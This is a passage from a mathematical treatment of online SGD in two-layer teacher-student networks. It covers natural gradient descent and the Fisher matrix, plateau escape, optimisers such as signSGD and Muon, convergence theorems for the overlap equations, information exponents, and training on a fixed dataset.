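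$$F=\frac{2}{\pi\sqrt{1+2Q}}\Big[I-\frac{2}{1+2Q}\frac{ww^{\mathsf T}}{N}\Big],\qquad F^{-1}=\frac{\pi}{2}\sqrt{1+2Q}\,\Big[I+2\,\frac{ww^{\mathsf T}}{N}\Big].$$

At Q = 1, the inverse Fisher information matrix multiplies a gradient along w by 8.2 and a gradient at right angles to w by 2.7. Because erf units saturate, the output responds less to a change in the length of w than to a change in its direction, and the natural gradient compensates for this.

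The effect is clearest near a perfect solution, where F equals the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. With a small learning rate, plain gradient descent shrinks an error in the length of w as $e^{-0.12t}$ and an error in its direction as $e^{-0.37t}$, where t = ηα. Natural gradient descent shrinks both as $e^{-t}$. The absolute rates mean little because η can be set separately for each algorithm, but no choice of η makes the two rates of plain gradient descent equal.

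### How the Fisher matrix differs from G

F and the overlap Gram matrix G both multiply a gradient, and both change during training. They are otherwise quite different.

| | Fisher matrix F | Overlap Gram matrix G |
|---|---|---|
| Space | Weights | Overlaps |
| Size for K = M = 3, N = 1,000 | 3,000 × 3,000 | 15 × 15 |
| What determines it | Activation function, input distribution, student weights | The overlaps' definitions and current values |
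| Role | Natural gradient descent uses its inverse | Appears without inversion under plain gradient descent |

Natural gradient descent does not remove the geometry that G describes. With the overlap Jacobian D, and the same rescaling of time as before, the overlaps move as

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt}=-D\,F^{-1}D^{\mathsf T}\,\nabla_\sigma L ,$$

so F⁻¹ goes between the two factors of $G=DD^{\mathsf T}$. For a single linear unit with uncorrelated inputs of variance 1, F is the identity. Natural and plain gradient descent are then the same algorithm, and G still bends the path of R and Q away from direct descent.

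### Why the equations still close

Multiplying by a matrix with N × N blocks could easily have brought in quantities other than the overlaps. Symmetry prevents this. Standard Gaussian inputs look the same in every direction, so the only special directions for F are those of the student's own weight vectors. Each block must therefore be a multiple of the identity plus a combination of the outer products $w_kw_l^{\mathsf T}$. For erf units, with $\Lambda_{ij}=(1+Q_{ii})(1+Q_{jj})-Q_{ij}^2$, the block is

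$$F_{ij}=\frac{2}{\pi\sqrt{\Lambda_{ij}}}\Big[I-\frac{(1+Q_{jj})w_iw_i^{\mathsf T}+(1+Q_{ii})w_jw_j^{\mathsf T}-Q_{ij}(w_iw_j^{\mathsf T}+w_jw_i^{\mathsf T})}{N\Lambda_{ij}}\Big].$$

Products of such blocks have the same form, and so do the blocks of the inverse:

$$(F^{-1})_{ij}=p_{ij}\,I+\frac1N\sum_{k,l}P^{ij}_{kl}\,w_kw_l^{\mathsf T}.$$

The numbers $p_{ij}$ and $P^{ij}_{kl}$ depend only on Q. *Analysis of Natural Gradient Descent for Multilayer Neural Networks* (Rattray and Saad, 1999) used this form to derive closed equations for R and Q. Each update moves a student vector along the input, as in plain gradient descent, and also along the student's own vectors, so taking inner products with teacher or student vectors produces only fields and overlaps.

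For a single erf unit with T = 1, writing A = 2∂L/∂Q and B = ∂L/∂R as before, the equations at small η are

$$\frac{dR}{dt}=-\frac{\pi}{2}\sqrt{1+2Q}\,\big[A(1+2Q)R+B(1+2R^2)\big],$$

$$\frac{dQ}{dt}=-\pi(1+2Q)^{3/2}\,(AQ+BR).$$

At finite η, dQ/dα again has an η² term, but only the identity part of F⁻¹ contributes to it. The input x has length about √N, while the extra steps along the student's vectors are shorter by a factor of √N, so their squares vanish when N is large.

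### Training at practical learning rates

Rattray and Saad first solved the equations for K = M = 2 at η = 0.05, without label noise. The small initial overlaps corresponded to an input dimension N of about a million. The error went through the same stages as under plain gradient descent, though the plateau was typically less pronounced. Reducing the initial overlaps by a factor of 1,000 lengthened the plateau, which is consistent with its length growing as the logarithm of N.

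A fair comparison requires choosing η separately for each algorithm, because the two respond so differently to it. Rattray and Saad calculated the learning-rate schedule that reduces the error most over a fixed training period. They then trained a student with two units on teachers with one, two and three units. *A statistical physics framework for optimal learning* (2025) similarly treats learning-rate schedules as controls on the overlap equations.

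Natural gradient descent outperformed plain gradient descent in all three comparisons. Its advantage was greatest for the one-unit teacher, where it had no obvious plateau. Plain gradient descent performed about equally well on all three teachers, which suggests that the symmetry between the student's units limited its performance more than the difficulty of the task did. On the plateau, natural gradient descent also had a lower error, because the student's weight vectors were shorter. It was slower only at the very beginning, when the student approached the symmetric state. A constant η equal to the schedule's average would have performed about as well, so these results did not depend on a finely adjusted schedule.

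For larger networks, Rattray and Saad assumed that the student units are equivalent and that each has one overlap value with its own teacher unit and another with every other teacher unit. This leaves four variables for any K = M. At the best learning rates, the time to escape the plateau grows as K² with natural gradient descent, whereas West and Saad had found $K^{8/3}$ for plain gradient descent. With ten times as many units, escaping therefore takes 100 times as many examples per input dimension with the natural gradient and about 460 times as many with the plain gradient.

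The learning rates explain these exponents. For plain gradient descent, the escape time is proportional to K/η, as shown in the previous section, and the best η on the plateau falls as $K^{-5/3}$, so the escape time grows as $K^{8/3}$. For natural gradient descent, the product ηα needed to escape does not grow with K, so the escape time grows as $K^2$ only because the best η falls as $K^{-2}$.

The four-variable description is exact only for symmetric starting points. Simulations of plain gradient descent from random starts agreed well with it up to K = 10, but the scaling laws extend to larger networks, where other fixed points might trap the student.

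The advantage persists late in training if the labels are noisy. With noise of variance σ² and η falling as 1/α, the error under natural gradient descent approaches

$$\epsilon_g\approx\frac{K\sigma^2}{2\alpha},$$

as Rattray and Saad, in *Transients and Asymptotics of Natural Gradient Learning*, reported in 1998. This is σ²/2 times the number of weights, KN, divided by the number of examples, αN, which matches the best methods that use all the examples at once. Plain gradient descent also reaches a 1/α decay, but with a larger coefficient, and its best schedule depends on K and on the lengths of the teacher's vectors. For very long teacher vectors the difference disappears, because F becomes nearly proportional to the identity.

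### Small learning rates and correlated teachers

When η is so small that the η² terms are negligible, the plateau disappears completely under natural gradient descent, although it still dominates training under plain gradient descent. Inoue, Park and Okada, in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, show why for K = M = 2. They follow the angle φ between the two student vectors close to the symmetric saddle, with κ for the angle between the two teacher vectors:

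$$\frac{d\varphi}{d\alpha}=c\,\eta\,\varphi\,\sin^2\kappa\ \text{ (plain)},\qquad \frac{d\varphi}{d\alpha}=\frac{2\eta}{\varphi}\tan^2\frac{\kappa}{2}\ \text{ (natural)}.$$

For orthogonal teacher vectors of length 1 and the loss used here, c is 0.066, the same as the growth rate 1/τ for K = 2 in the previous section. Under natural gradient descent, by contrast, φ² grows at a constant rate, and the saddle repels the student.

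For the angle to grow to 0.1 radians, plain gradient descent needs ηα ≈ 35 if the angle starts at 0.01 and ηα ≈ 70 if it starts at 0.001. Natural gradient descent needs ηα ≈ 0.0025 in both cases.

The 1/φ is the product of two factors. The gradient that separates the units is proportional to φ, and the corresponding entry of F⁻¹ is proportional to 1/φ² because separating nearly identical units changes the outputs only in proportion to φ². For two erf units with the plateau value Q = 1/3 and gradients at right angles to both student vectors, F⁻¹ multiplies the difference between the two units' gradients by 64 when the student vectors are at right angles to each other, and by about 3,100 when they are 8 degrees apart. It multiplies the sum of the gradients by a factor close to 1 in both cases.

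This also suggests why a plateau returns at larger learning rates, an effect Rattray and Saad attribute to fluctuations. F⁻¹ amplifies both the average gradient and the noise from individual examples. Most of this noise is at right angles to the teacher's vectors, so it can separate the student units without aligning them with particular teacher units. A small η avoids the plateau but is not necessarily the fastest choice. In the K = M = 2 comparison, even the best schedule produced a plateau.

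Correlated teacher vectors increase the difference between the algorithms. Inoue and colleagues solved the equations numerically and found that the plateau under plain gradient descent lengthens roughly as $\kappa^{-3}$ as the angle between the teacher vectors shrinks. The growth rate near the saddle falls as $\kappa^2$, which explains most of this increase but not the full exponent. Natural gradient descent had almost no plateau at any correlation they tried, provided that $\eta$ was small enough relative to the student's initial overlap with the teacher. Simulations with N = 1,000 and random initial weights behaved similarly. They did not optimise $\eta$ separately for the two methods, so their results are more reliable for how each method responds to correlation than for how much faster one is than the other.

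### When two student units coincide

If two student units have exactly the same weights, a small change in the difference between those weights does not affect the outputs to first order. F is then singular, so the natural gradient, which requires its inverse, is undefined at the point that causes the plateau. Rattray and Saad therefore could not expand their equations around that point the way Saad and Solla had for plain gradient descent.

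Amari and colleagues studied the region around this point for two erf units with trainable output weights. When the hidden units coincide, the output depends only on the sum of the two output weights, so all the weight settings along a line compute the same function. Under plain gradient descent, one part of this line can attract the weights while another part repels them. The student then drifts slowly along the attracting part until it reaches the repelling part and escapes.

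Replacing the difference u between the weight vectors with variables proportional to |u|² and |u|³ collapses the line u = 0 to a single point. Under natural gradient descent, the student passes through this point at finite speed.

If a single unit can represent the teacher, the line itself is the solution. Under plain gradient descent, u then shrinks at a rate proportional to |u|³, which gives the $1/\sqrt\alpha$ decay that Richert and colleagues found along their soft directions. The natural gradient restores exponential convergence. Amari and colleagues derive these results by keeping only the leading terms near the line, and their formulas do not apply to ReLU units.

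They also found that the attracting part of the line generally disappears when the network has two or more outputs. Plateaus can still occur because ordinary saddles remain. In a simulation with 1,000 inputs, adding a second output shortened the plateau only slightly.

### Costs and approximations

All these gains are for an algorithm that knows F exactly, and therefore knows the distribution of the inputs. In their 1998 report, Rattray and Saad called this the method's major drawback. Inverting F also takes a lot of computation, since F has nine trillion entries for three units and a million inputs. A small error in F can also cause a large error in its inverse when units nearly coincide, which is where the method helps most.

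Researchers proposed several remedies:

- Yang and Amari invert F block by block in about N² operations when N is much larger than K. This requires inputs that are Gaussian and uncorrelated, at least after preprocessing.
- Matrix momentum, which Scarpetta, Rattray and Saad adapted from Orr and Leen, averages and inverts F gradually during training. Rattray and Saad report that it approximates natural gradient descent closely, at the cost of another parameter to set.
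- The adaptive method of Amari, Park and Fukumizu estimates the inverse directly from the examples, without knowing the input distribution. Amari and colleagues reproduce a learning curve in which it avoids the plateaus of plain gradient descent.
- Unit-wise methods keep only the block of F that belongs to each unit's incoming weights. Amari and colleagues argue that this still speeds up learning near coinciding units, because the output unit's block becomes nearly singular there.

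The argument for unit-wise methods does not apply to a soft committee machine, whose output weights are fixed. The factor that separates similar hidden units comes from the off-diagonal blocks of F, which link different units. Without these blocks, F⁻¹ stays bounded when two units coincide, and the difference between the units grows only exponentially, as under plain gradient descent. An approximation that drops the blocks to save computation can therefore lose the part of the natural gradient that removes the plateau.

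### Sign-based methods, Muon and Adam

Recent high-dimensional theories cover optimisers used to train large networks, but mostly on linear models. *Exact risk curves of signSGD in High-Dimensions* (Xiao, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) studies signSGD on linear regression with Gaussian inputs. SignSGD keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and is a simple stand-in for the adaptive optimiser Adam. The analysis generally needs one equation for each of the N directions of the input covariance, but a single equation for the error is enough when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

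In that simple case, with Gaussian label noise or none and the best learning rate for each method, the error of signSGD decays at 4/π² ≈ 0.41 times the rate for SGD. SignSGD can outperform SGD when label noise has heavy tails, because taking signs limits the effect of extreme examples.

SignSGD can also help when the inputs are uncorrelated but have very different variances. On average, it then divides each gradient entry by the standard deviation of the corresponding input, which reduces the slowdown from the low-variance inputs to about its square root. Randomly rotating the inputs removes this benefit, because all inputs then have nearly the same variance, while the variance still differs between directions. Xiao and colleagues conjecture from a heuristic calculation that Adam behaves similarly.

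Muon treats the gradient of a layer as a matrix and sets all its non-zero singular values to 1, so weak directions get steps as large as strong ones in any basis. *Phases of Muon* (Paquette, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) compares it with signSGD on a linear model that learns a teacher matrix. With uncorrelated inputs of equal variance and tuned learning rates, Muon was 0.5 to 1.46 times as fast as signSGD. With unequal variances and large batches, Muon achieved the square-root improvement in any basis, while signSGD lost it in a random basis.

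Even then, Muon was not always faster. Paquette and colleagues let the covariance eigenvalues fall as $i^{-a}$, where $i$ is the eigenvalue's rank. Muon was faster than signSGD when $a$ exceeded 2 and enough of the error lay in low-variance directions. SignSGD was at least as fast as Muon when $a$ was below 1. For $a$ between 1 and 2, which method was faster could depend on the target error.

These linear results neither confirm nor contradict the gain that Rattray and Saad found. For a single linear unit with uncorrelated, equal-variance inputs, F is the identity, so natural gradient descent has no advantage. The gain in a committee machine comes from separating similar hidden units, and a linear regression model has no hidden units.

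A few analyses go beyond linear regression. *On The Concurrence of Layer-wise Preconditioning Methods and Provable Feature Learning* (2025) studies KFAC, which approximates the Fisher matrix layer by layer, in a two-layer network whose target depends on one direction of the input. When the input variances are unequal, one full-batch SGD step can learn a direction poorly aligned with the target, even with plenty of data, and KFAC corrects this. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) finds that Muon's speed-up in a solvable memory model grows at least in proportion to the size of the model's groups of related facts. In *A Full Adam Theorem for Spectral Heavy-Tail Onset* (2026), Liu writes equations for Adam in terms of teacher-student overlaps, but they close only under strong additional assumptions, and Liu does not compare Adam's speed with gradient descent's.

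Muon could plausibly shorten the plateaus of a committee machine. When two student units are nearly identical, the gradient matrix has a large singular value for their common motion and a small one for their difference, and Muon would make these singular values equal. The batch would have to be large enough for the small component to exceed the noise. The model of Paquette and colleagues cannot be used to test this because, as they point out, it does not capture feature learning.

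## What has been proved about the reduced equations

We have treated the overlap equations as exact, but they are an approximation for a network of finite size. Mathematicians have turned the argument for them, that the average changes add up faster than the fluctuations around them, into theorems. Most of these theorems hold the learning time fixed as N grows, so they don't fully cover the start of training, when a student with random weights can need a learning time that grows with N.

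### The convergence theorem

Goldt and colleagues proved the best-known result for two-layer networks. Let $m^\mu$ be the list of all overlaps and second-layer weights after μ examples of an SGD run, and let m(α) be the solution of the differential equations from the same starting point. For any fixed learning time $\alpha_{\max}$,

$$\max_{\mu\le \alpha_{\max}N}\ \mathbb E\,\big\|m^\mu-m(\mu/N)\big\|\ \le\ \frac{C(\alpha_{\max})}{\sqrt N}.$$

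C does not depend on the input length N, so quadrupling N halves the bound. The theorem bounds the distance at each moment averaged over many runs, not the largest distance within one run. It also gives no value for C, so we cannot use it to determine whether N = 784 is large enough for 1% accuracy.

The proof has three parts. The first shows that the average change in the overlaps from one example, given the current weights, equals the right-hand side of the differential equations divided by N, up to an error of order $N^{-3/2}$. Over a number of steps proportional to N, these errors add up to at most order $1/\sqrt N$.

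The random part of each change has a variance of order $1/N^2$. These random parts largely cancel, so after order $N$ steps they add up to a deviation of order $1/\sqrt N$.

The last part deals with feedback, since an early deviation alters all later rates. Goldt and colleagues use a coupling argument that Wang, Hu and Lu had applied to another online learning problem. They construct a comparison process that has the same random changes as the SGD run but takes its average changes from the differential equations. This process stays close to the run by the first estimate and close to the deterministic solution by the second. The comparison with the deterministic solution needs the equations' right-hand sides to be Lipschitz, meaning they change by at most a constant $L$ times the change in the overlaps. A deviation can then grow by a factor of at most $e^{L\alpha}$.

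This exponential is why C can grow quickly with the learning time, and it reflects real growth in the dynamics. On the plateau of a committee with three units and η = 0.1, small differences between student units grow exponentially, by a factor of 100 over a learning time of 1,000. For N = 10,000, that is enough to turn a fluctuation of 0.01 into one of order 1, so two runs with identical starting overlaps can leave the plateau at noticeably different times.

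### What the assumptions exclude

Goldt and colleagues assume that the activation function and its first two derivatives are bounded. This allows erf units but excludes linear and ReLU units, although the paper uses the equations for those too. They also assume standard Gaussian inputs, fixed K and M, and initial overlaps that are given and bounded.

A bounded activation function does not by itself keep the student's weight vectors short. The update of Q contains the student's fields, whose variances are the diagonal entries of Q, so a complete proof has to rule out runaway growth. Veiga, Stephan and colleagues (2022), in *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks*, say that their proof fixes this and other holes in the earlier one. Their bound on the expected largest error in any overlap, after a rescaled time t, is

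$$e^{Ct}\,\log(K)\,\sqrt{\delta t},$$

where δt is the time that one example takes up. With K and η fixed, δt is 1/N and the rate is $1/\sqrt N$ as before, but now the exponential is explicit and the dependence on K is very weak.

The theorem of Veiga and colleagues requires only that the activation function has a bounded slope and that the right-hand sides of the equations are Lipschitz. Linear units meet both conditions, because their equations are linear in the overlaps. ReLU units meet the first, but their equations stop being Lipschitz wherever two weight vectors are parallel. Successful training ends at such a point, with student vectors parallel to teacher vectors. The theorem can therefore cover a ReLU student early in training, while its vectors are well separated from one another and from the teacher's, but not its final approach to the solution.

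The Gaussian assumption can be weakened too. Reza Gheissari and Aukosh Jagannath prove in *Universality of high-dimensional scaling limits of stochastic gradient descent* that the same differential equations hold for any inputs whose components are independent and have mean 0, variance 1 and enough finite moments. The loss must have smooth derivatives that grow no faster than a polynomial, which allows squared units but rules out ReLU units.

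Their theorem also requires that no weight vector be concentrated on a few inputs at the start. Otherwise a field can be far from Gaussian. If a student vector has a single non-zero entry, for example, its field is proportional to one input component, which may always be +1 or −1. Random weights do not have this problem. Most of the proof shows that SGD keeps the weights spread out for a number of steps proportional to N. Gheissari and Jagannath also give an example, a student with squared units, in which a concentrated start leads to different equations even though the starting overlaps are the same.

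### Limit theorems for summary statistics

Some problems need reduced variables other than overlaps. *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD*, by Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, treats any fixed number of reduced variables, which it calls summary statistics.

Write u for the statistics, θ for the weights, scaled so that each weight vector has a length of order 1, and δ for the step size. Let Φ be the average loss and V the covariance matrix of the gradient noise, which is the difference between the gradient on one example and the gradient of Φ. With D = ∂u/∂θ as before, and time t equal to δ times the number of steps, the statistics follow

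$$du=\Big[-D\,\nabla\Phi+\frac{\delta}{2}\sum_{a,b}V_{ab}\,\frac{\partial^2u}{\partial\theta_a\partial\theta_b}\Big]dt+\big(\delta\,DVD^{\mathsf T}\big)^{1/2}dB$$

in the limit of large N, where B is Brownian motion, the standard model of accumulated random noise. The main condition is the asymptotic closability described earlier, under which both brackets become functions of u alone.

The Jacobian D appears in both the drift and the noise. In the drift, it converts the gradient of Φ into motion of the statistics. Because Φ depends on the weights only through u, the first term is $-G\nabla_u\Phi$. In the noise, D converts random changes in the weights into random changes in the statistics. The resulting matrix, $DVD^{\mathsf T}$, would equal G if the gradient noise had variance 1 in every direction and no correlations.

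The middle term is a correction that gradient flow lacks. It is the general form of the η² term in Saad and Solla's equations, so it affects Q but not R. For $Q_{ii}$, it equals δ times the total variance of the gradient noise in unit i. That variance grows in proportion to N, and our online SGD rule has δ = η/N in this scaling, so the factors of N cancel. Ben Arous et al. call a step size proportional to 1/N critical. If δ shrinks faster than 1/N, the correction vanishes and the statistics follow gradient flow.

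The correction can decide whether learning succeeds at all. Take a problem in which every example is a noisy matrix $s\,vv^{\mathsf T}$ plus independent Gaussian noise, and the task is to find the unit vector v. Let m be the overlap of the student's vector with v, and r² the squared length of the rest of the student's vector. With δ = c/N, the limiting equations are

$$\frac{dm}{dt}=4m\,(s-m^2-r^2),\qquad \frac{dr^2}{dt}=-8\,(m^2+r^2)(r^2-c).$$

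Under gradient flow, c is zero, r² decays to zero, and a small overlap eventually grows for any positive signal strength s. At the critical step size, noise holds r² at c, and a small overlap grows only if s is larger than c.

### When the limit is random

For ordinary overlaps, the noise term disappears as N grows. The row of D for $R_{in}$ is a teacher vector of length about 1, the gradient noise along it has variance of order 1, and the factor δ = η/N sends the product to zero. For this reason, the natural statistics have a deterministic limit in all the examples in *High-dimensional limit theorems for SGD*.

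Close to a fixed point the picture changes, because there the deterministic motion is itself tiny. To see what happens, we magnify the overlap and follow $\tilde m=\sqrt N\,m$. Magnifying by √N multiplies the noise term by N, which cancels the 1/N in the step size. In the matrix problem with c = 1, once r² has settled at 1,

$$d\tilde m = 4(s-1)\,\tilde m\,dt+2\sqrt2\,dB .$$

This is an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, in which the overlap moves randomly and also drifts towards zero if s < 1 or away from it if s > 1. Random initial weights start in this magnified region because their overlaps are of order 1/√N.

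Even when the equations are deterministic, the outcome can also depend on the random initial weights. Ben Arous and his co-authors study a classification task with four clusters of inputs, in which opposite clusters share a label. For a network with four hidden units and Gaussian initial weights, they follow 22 statistics in the limit of small clusters and find that training first settles on a poor classifier with probability 29/32. That probability goes to zero as the hidden layer gets wider.

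### Why random starts need a separate theory

If we fix the learning time α and let N go to infinity, a random student's initial overlaps with the teacher become zero. Veiga and colleagues point out that a student with no initial correlation with the teacher never specialises under the differential equations. At finite N the initial overlaps are about 1/√N, so the student does specialise, but the time this takes grows with N. A theorem that fixes α before N grows therefore cannot describe this specialisation.

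Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2020), in *Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference*, worked out how many examples are needed to escape from such a start. They consider one student vector and one teacher vector, and rescale the student to a fixed length after every step. The average loss is then a function φ(R) of a single overlap. Their information exponent, k, is the order of the first derivative of φ that is not zero at R = 0. (For the student to move towards the teacher, this derivative must be negative.)

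For Gaussian inputs, k can be read off the activation function. Expand g in normalised Hermite polynomials, which are proportional to 1, x, x² − 1, x³ − 3x and so on, and which are uncorrelated with one another when x is a standard normal variable. If $u_j$ is the coefficient of the polynomial of degree j, and Q = T = 1, then

$$\epsilon_g=\sum_{j\ge1}u_j^2\,(1-R^j),$$

so k is the smallest j ≥ 1 for which $u_j$ is not zero. Near R = 0, the overlap grows at a rate proportional to $\eta R^{k-1}$.

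| Exponent k | Activation functions | Examples needed to escape, up to constants and logarithmic corrections | Value of that expression at N = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x, x³, ReLU, erf | N | 3,000 |
| 2 | x², $\lvert x\rvert$ | N ln N | 24,000 |
| 3 | x³ − 3x | N² | 9 million |

For k = 1, the growth rate of R does not vanish at R = 0, so R reaches order 1 in a learning time that does not depend on N. For k = 2, R grows exponentially and takes a learning time proportional to ln N to go from 1/√N to order 1.

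For k = 3, gradient flow needs ηα ≈ √N because the growth rate is proportional to R². With a fixed η, that would mean about $N^{3/2}$ examples. But random steps also move R, by about $\eta\sqrt{\alpha/N}$ in total, and rescaling the student after each step shrinks R further. Keeping these effects smaller than the initial overlap of 1/√N requires η²α to stay of order 1. Together, the two conditions give η ≈ 1/√N and α ≈ N, which is N² examples. The same reasoning gives $N^{k-1}$ examples for any larger k.

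Ben Arous and colleagues prove that these counts are sufficient up to logarithmic factors and that fewer examples are not enough. For k ≥ 3, the lower bound assumes that η is as small as the argument above requires. If η only has to stay bounded, their method gives the weaker lower bound $N^{k/2}$.

When k is 2 or more, nearly all the data are used for the escape. In simulations with N = 3,000, the overlap from a random start stayed small for most of the run, which was 300,000 examples long for x² and 90 million for x³ − 3x. When the overlap started at 0.5, runs of 1.5 million examples were more than enough for both functions. The escape is very sensitive to small changes in the activation function. The function x³ has exponent 1, but subtracting 3x removes the linear part that a student can detect from a random start.

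### Refinements for a single teacher unit

For squared units we can also find the constant in front of N ln N. Arnaboldi, Krzakala and colleagues (2023), in *Escaping mediocrity*, derive for a student of fixed length and labels without noise

$$\frac{dR}{dt}=4(1-6\eta)\,R\,(1-R^2),\qquad t=\eta\alpha .$$

An overlap that starts at R = 1/√N reaches order 1 at α ≈ ln N / [8η(1 − 6η)]. The best learning rate is 1/12, which gives about 3N ln N examples, or 72,000 for N = 3,000. No learning rate above 1/6 works. Arnaboldi and colleagues calculated the leading effect of randomness on the escape time and found that it does not help the student escape, so the deterministic equation is good enough if it starts from the right overlap. Adding student units shortened the escape time only by a constant factor.

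*Limit Theorems for Stochastic Gradient Descent in High-Dimensional Single-Layer Networks* (Rangriz, 2025) studies the critical step size when the student's length is free to change. The exponent k still matters in this case. For k ≥ 3, and with the student's length at its fixed point, the magnified overlap √N R follows an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process that pulls it back to zero. This is why η has to shrink as N grows for such activation functions.

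For k = 2, the overlap can be pushed away from zero or pulled back toward it. With squared units and no label noise, Rangriz's equations have a stable fixed point where the student is shorter than the teacher and the overlap is pushed away from zero. If the noise variance exceeds 4, twice the variance of the clean labels, learning rates just below the point of divergence make the student longer than the teacher. The overlap is then pulled back toward zero, and the student does not escape on this timescale.

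Other recent work extends the sample counts to ordinary SGD without rescaling. *Limitations of SGD for Multi-Index Models Beyond Statistical Queries* (2026) proves a lower bound of roughly $N^{k-1}$ steps for k ≥ 2. *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data* (2025) gives an upper bound for inputs whose variance differs between directions. For k ≥ 3, the number of examples is, up to a factor that may grow arbitrarily slowly,

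$$\frac{1}{m_0^{2(k-2)}\,\Theta^2},$$

where $m_0$ is the initial correlation between student and teacher and Θ² is the share of the total input variance that lies along the teacher's direction. With equal variances, $m_0^2$ is about 1/N and Θ² is 1/N, and we get $N^{k-1}$ again. Inputs that vary mostly along the teacher's direction make the task much easier.

The exponent describes a particular algorithm as well as a task. *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD* (Damian, Nichani and colleagues, 2023) shows that online SGD on a smoothed loss needs only about $N^{k/2}$ examples, or $N^{3/2}$ instead of N² for k = 3. Transforming the labels can help even more. For example, squaring the labels of x³ − 3x gives an even function with exponent 2. *From Information to Generative Exponent* (2025) defines the generative exponent as the smallest exponent that such transformations can reach,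 and shows that the learning rate can determine whether this exponent or the original one governs training. Reusing examples has a similar effect, which the next section covers.

Committees with several units do not fit this classification exactly. An erf unit has exponent k = 1, which matches the fast first phase of training, but specialisation behaves more like k = 2 and takes the N ln N examples we estimated for the plateau. In 2022, Veiga and colleagues still listed a general proof for two-layer networks as an open question.

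### From a few hidden units to very wide layers

These results all assume that K stays fixed while N grows. Mean-field theory instead lets K go to infinity and describes the student by the distribution of its weight vectors. Veiga and colleagues connect the two approaches by letting both the learning rate and the width depend on N. Their network averages its hidden units instead of summing them, so η/K controls the step size. If η/K is proportional to $N^{-\beta}$, there are four cases.

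| Value of β | Behaviour as N grows |
|---|---|
| β > 0 | The η² term vanishes, and the student can reach zero error even with noisy labels, using about $N^{1+\beta}$ examples |
| β = 0 | Saad and Solla's equations hold, and label noise leaves a final error |
| −½ < β < 0 | The η² term dominates, and R stays at its initial value |
| β < −½ | The theorem does not guarantee a deterministic limit |

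A wide layer and a small learning rate therefore suppress noise in the same way, as they do for students with averaged outputs. Veiga and colleagues tested β = ½ with eight student units. The final error should then fall as $N^{-0.5}$, and they fitted exponents between −0.46 and −0.50.

The theorem allows wide layers, but the number of equations grows with K², so they become impractical when K is large. Arnaboldi, Stephan and colleagues (2023), in *From high-dimensional & mean-field dynamics to dimensionless ODEs*, reduce this number by splitting each student vector into a part in the span of the teacher's vectors and a part orthogonal to it. They keep only the length of the orthogonal part and treat its direction as random and independent of the other units. This leaves M + 1 variables per student unit. With K = 1,000 and M = 3, the total falls from 503,500 to 4,000.

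The orthogonal parts are not really independent, and Arnaboldi and colleagues do not say that they are. The approximation works because each unit responds to an average over all the others, in which the individual overlaps largely cancel. For small η/K, bounded activation functions with bounded derivatives, and initial weights with no preferred direction, they prove that up to time t the shorter equations give the same generalisation error to within about

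$$C\,e^{Ct}\left(\frac{\sqrt{\log (Kt)}}{\sqrt K}+\frac1{\sqrt N}\right).$$

As K goes to infinity, the shorter equations become the mean-field description, but for a distribution over M + 1 variables instead of N. The error bound still contains the factor $e^{Ct}$, so this theorem has the same difficulty with random starts as the earlier ones. When the escape time grows as a power of N, $e^{Ct}$ at that time grows exponentially in that power, and K would have to be equally large for the bound to be useful.

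*Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time* (2025) avoids this for one family of tasks. The teacher has a single unit whose activation function is an even polynomial with non-negative Hermite coefficients and k ≥ 4. For these tasks, the mean-field description holds throughout a training time polynomial in N if the width is also polynomial in N. The number of examples is a power of N whose exponent is proportional to k, whereas in the neural tangent kernel regime the exponent is proportional to the degree of the polynomial, which can be much larger than k.

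Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, analyse online SGD when the teacher is also wide, with many orthogonal units, an even activation function with k > 2, and output weights that may fall off as a power law. The student learns each teacher unit abruptly after a wait that is long, and longer for units with smaller output weights. Many such drops at different times add up to a smooth power-law decline in the total error, so a learning curve without visible plateaus can still consist of many separate escapes from plateaus.

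## Reused examples and wide hidden layers

Most of the theorems above assume fresh examples and a fixed number of hidden units, but many real training runs violate both assumptions. When training reuses examples, the weights come to depend on the training inputs, and R and Q no longer determine their own rates of change. When the hidden layers are about as wide as the input, R and Q still obey closed equations, but tracking them instead of the weights no longer reduces the number of variables. Both problems arise even with Gaussian inputs.

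### A linear student on a fixed training set

Suppose that the training set has P examples and that each step uses one of them, picked at random. The learning time α now counts every step, including repeats. For a single linear unit with noiseless labels, the average step over the training set is

$$\langle w'-w\rangle=-\frac{\eta}{N}\,A\,(w-w^*),\qquad A=\frac1P\sum_{\mu=1}^{P}x^\mu x^{\mu\mathsf T}.$$

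A is the covariance matrix of the training inputs. With fresh examples, the identity matrix takes its place. The inner product with the teacher's vector gives

$$\frac{dR}{d\alpha}=\eta\left[\frac{w^{*\mathsf T}Aw^*}{N}-\frac{w^{*\mathsf T}Aw}{N}\right].$$

The last term is a new overlap. Its own equation contains $w^{*\mathsf T}A^2w/N$, the next one contains $A^3$, and the list never ends.

The way out is to split the weight vectors into components along the eigenvectors of A. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue a, the average difference between student and teacher shrinks as $e^{-\eta a\alpha}$. If ρ(a) is the distribution of eigenvalues, T = 1, and the student starts at right angles to the teacher, then

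$$R(\alpha)=1-\int\rho(a)\,e^{-\eta a\alpha}\,da .$$

For large N, the non-zero eigenvalues lie between $(1-\sqrt{N/P})^2$ and $(1+\sqrt{N/P})^2$. With P = 4N, they range from 0.25 to 2.25, so the student learns some directions nine times as fast as others. If P is smaller than N, a fraction 1 − P/N of the eigenvalues are zero, and the student learns nothing along the corresponding directions.

With P = N/2, for example, R stops at ½ and the generalisation error at half its initial value, although the student fits every training example perfectly. The student's field then equals the teacher's on each of these examples, so the covariance of the two fields over the training set is 1, twice R. In general, this covariance is $w^{*\mathsf T}Aw/N$, which weights the overlap along each eigenvector of $A$ by the corresponding eigenvalue.

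Label noise of variance σ² makes matters worse. If P exceeds N and a student with a small learning rate trains until its training error stops falling, the noise leaves a generalisation error of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2(P/N-1)} .$$

This is σ²/2 at P = 2N and diverges as P approaches N. Most of the error lies along directions with small eigenvalues. The student learns these directions last, so stopping early can lower the error.

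### An approximate closure for erf units

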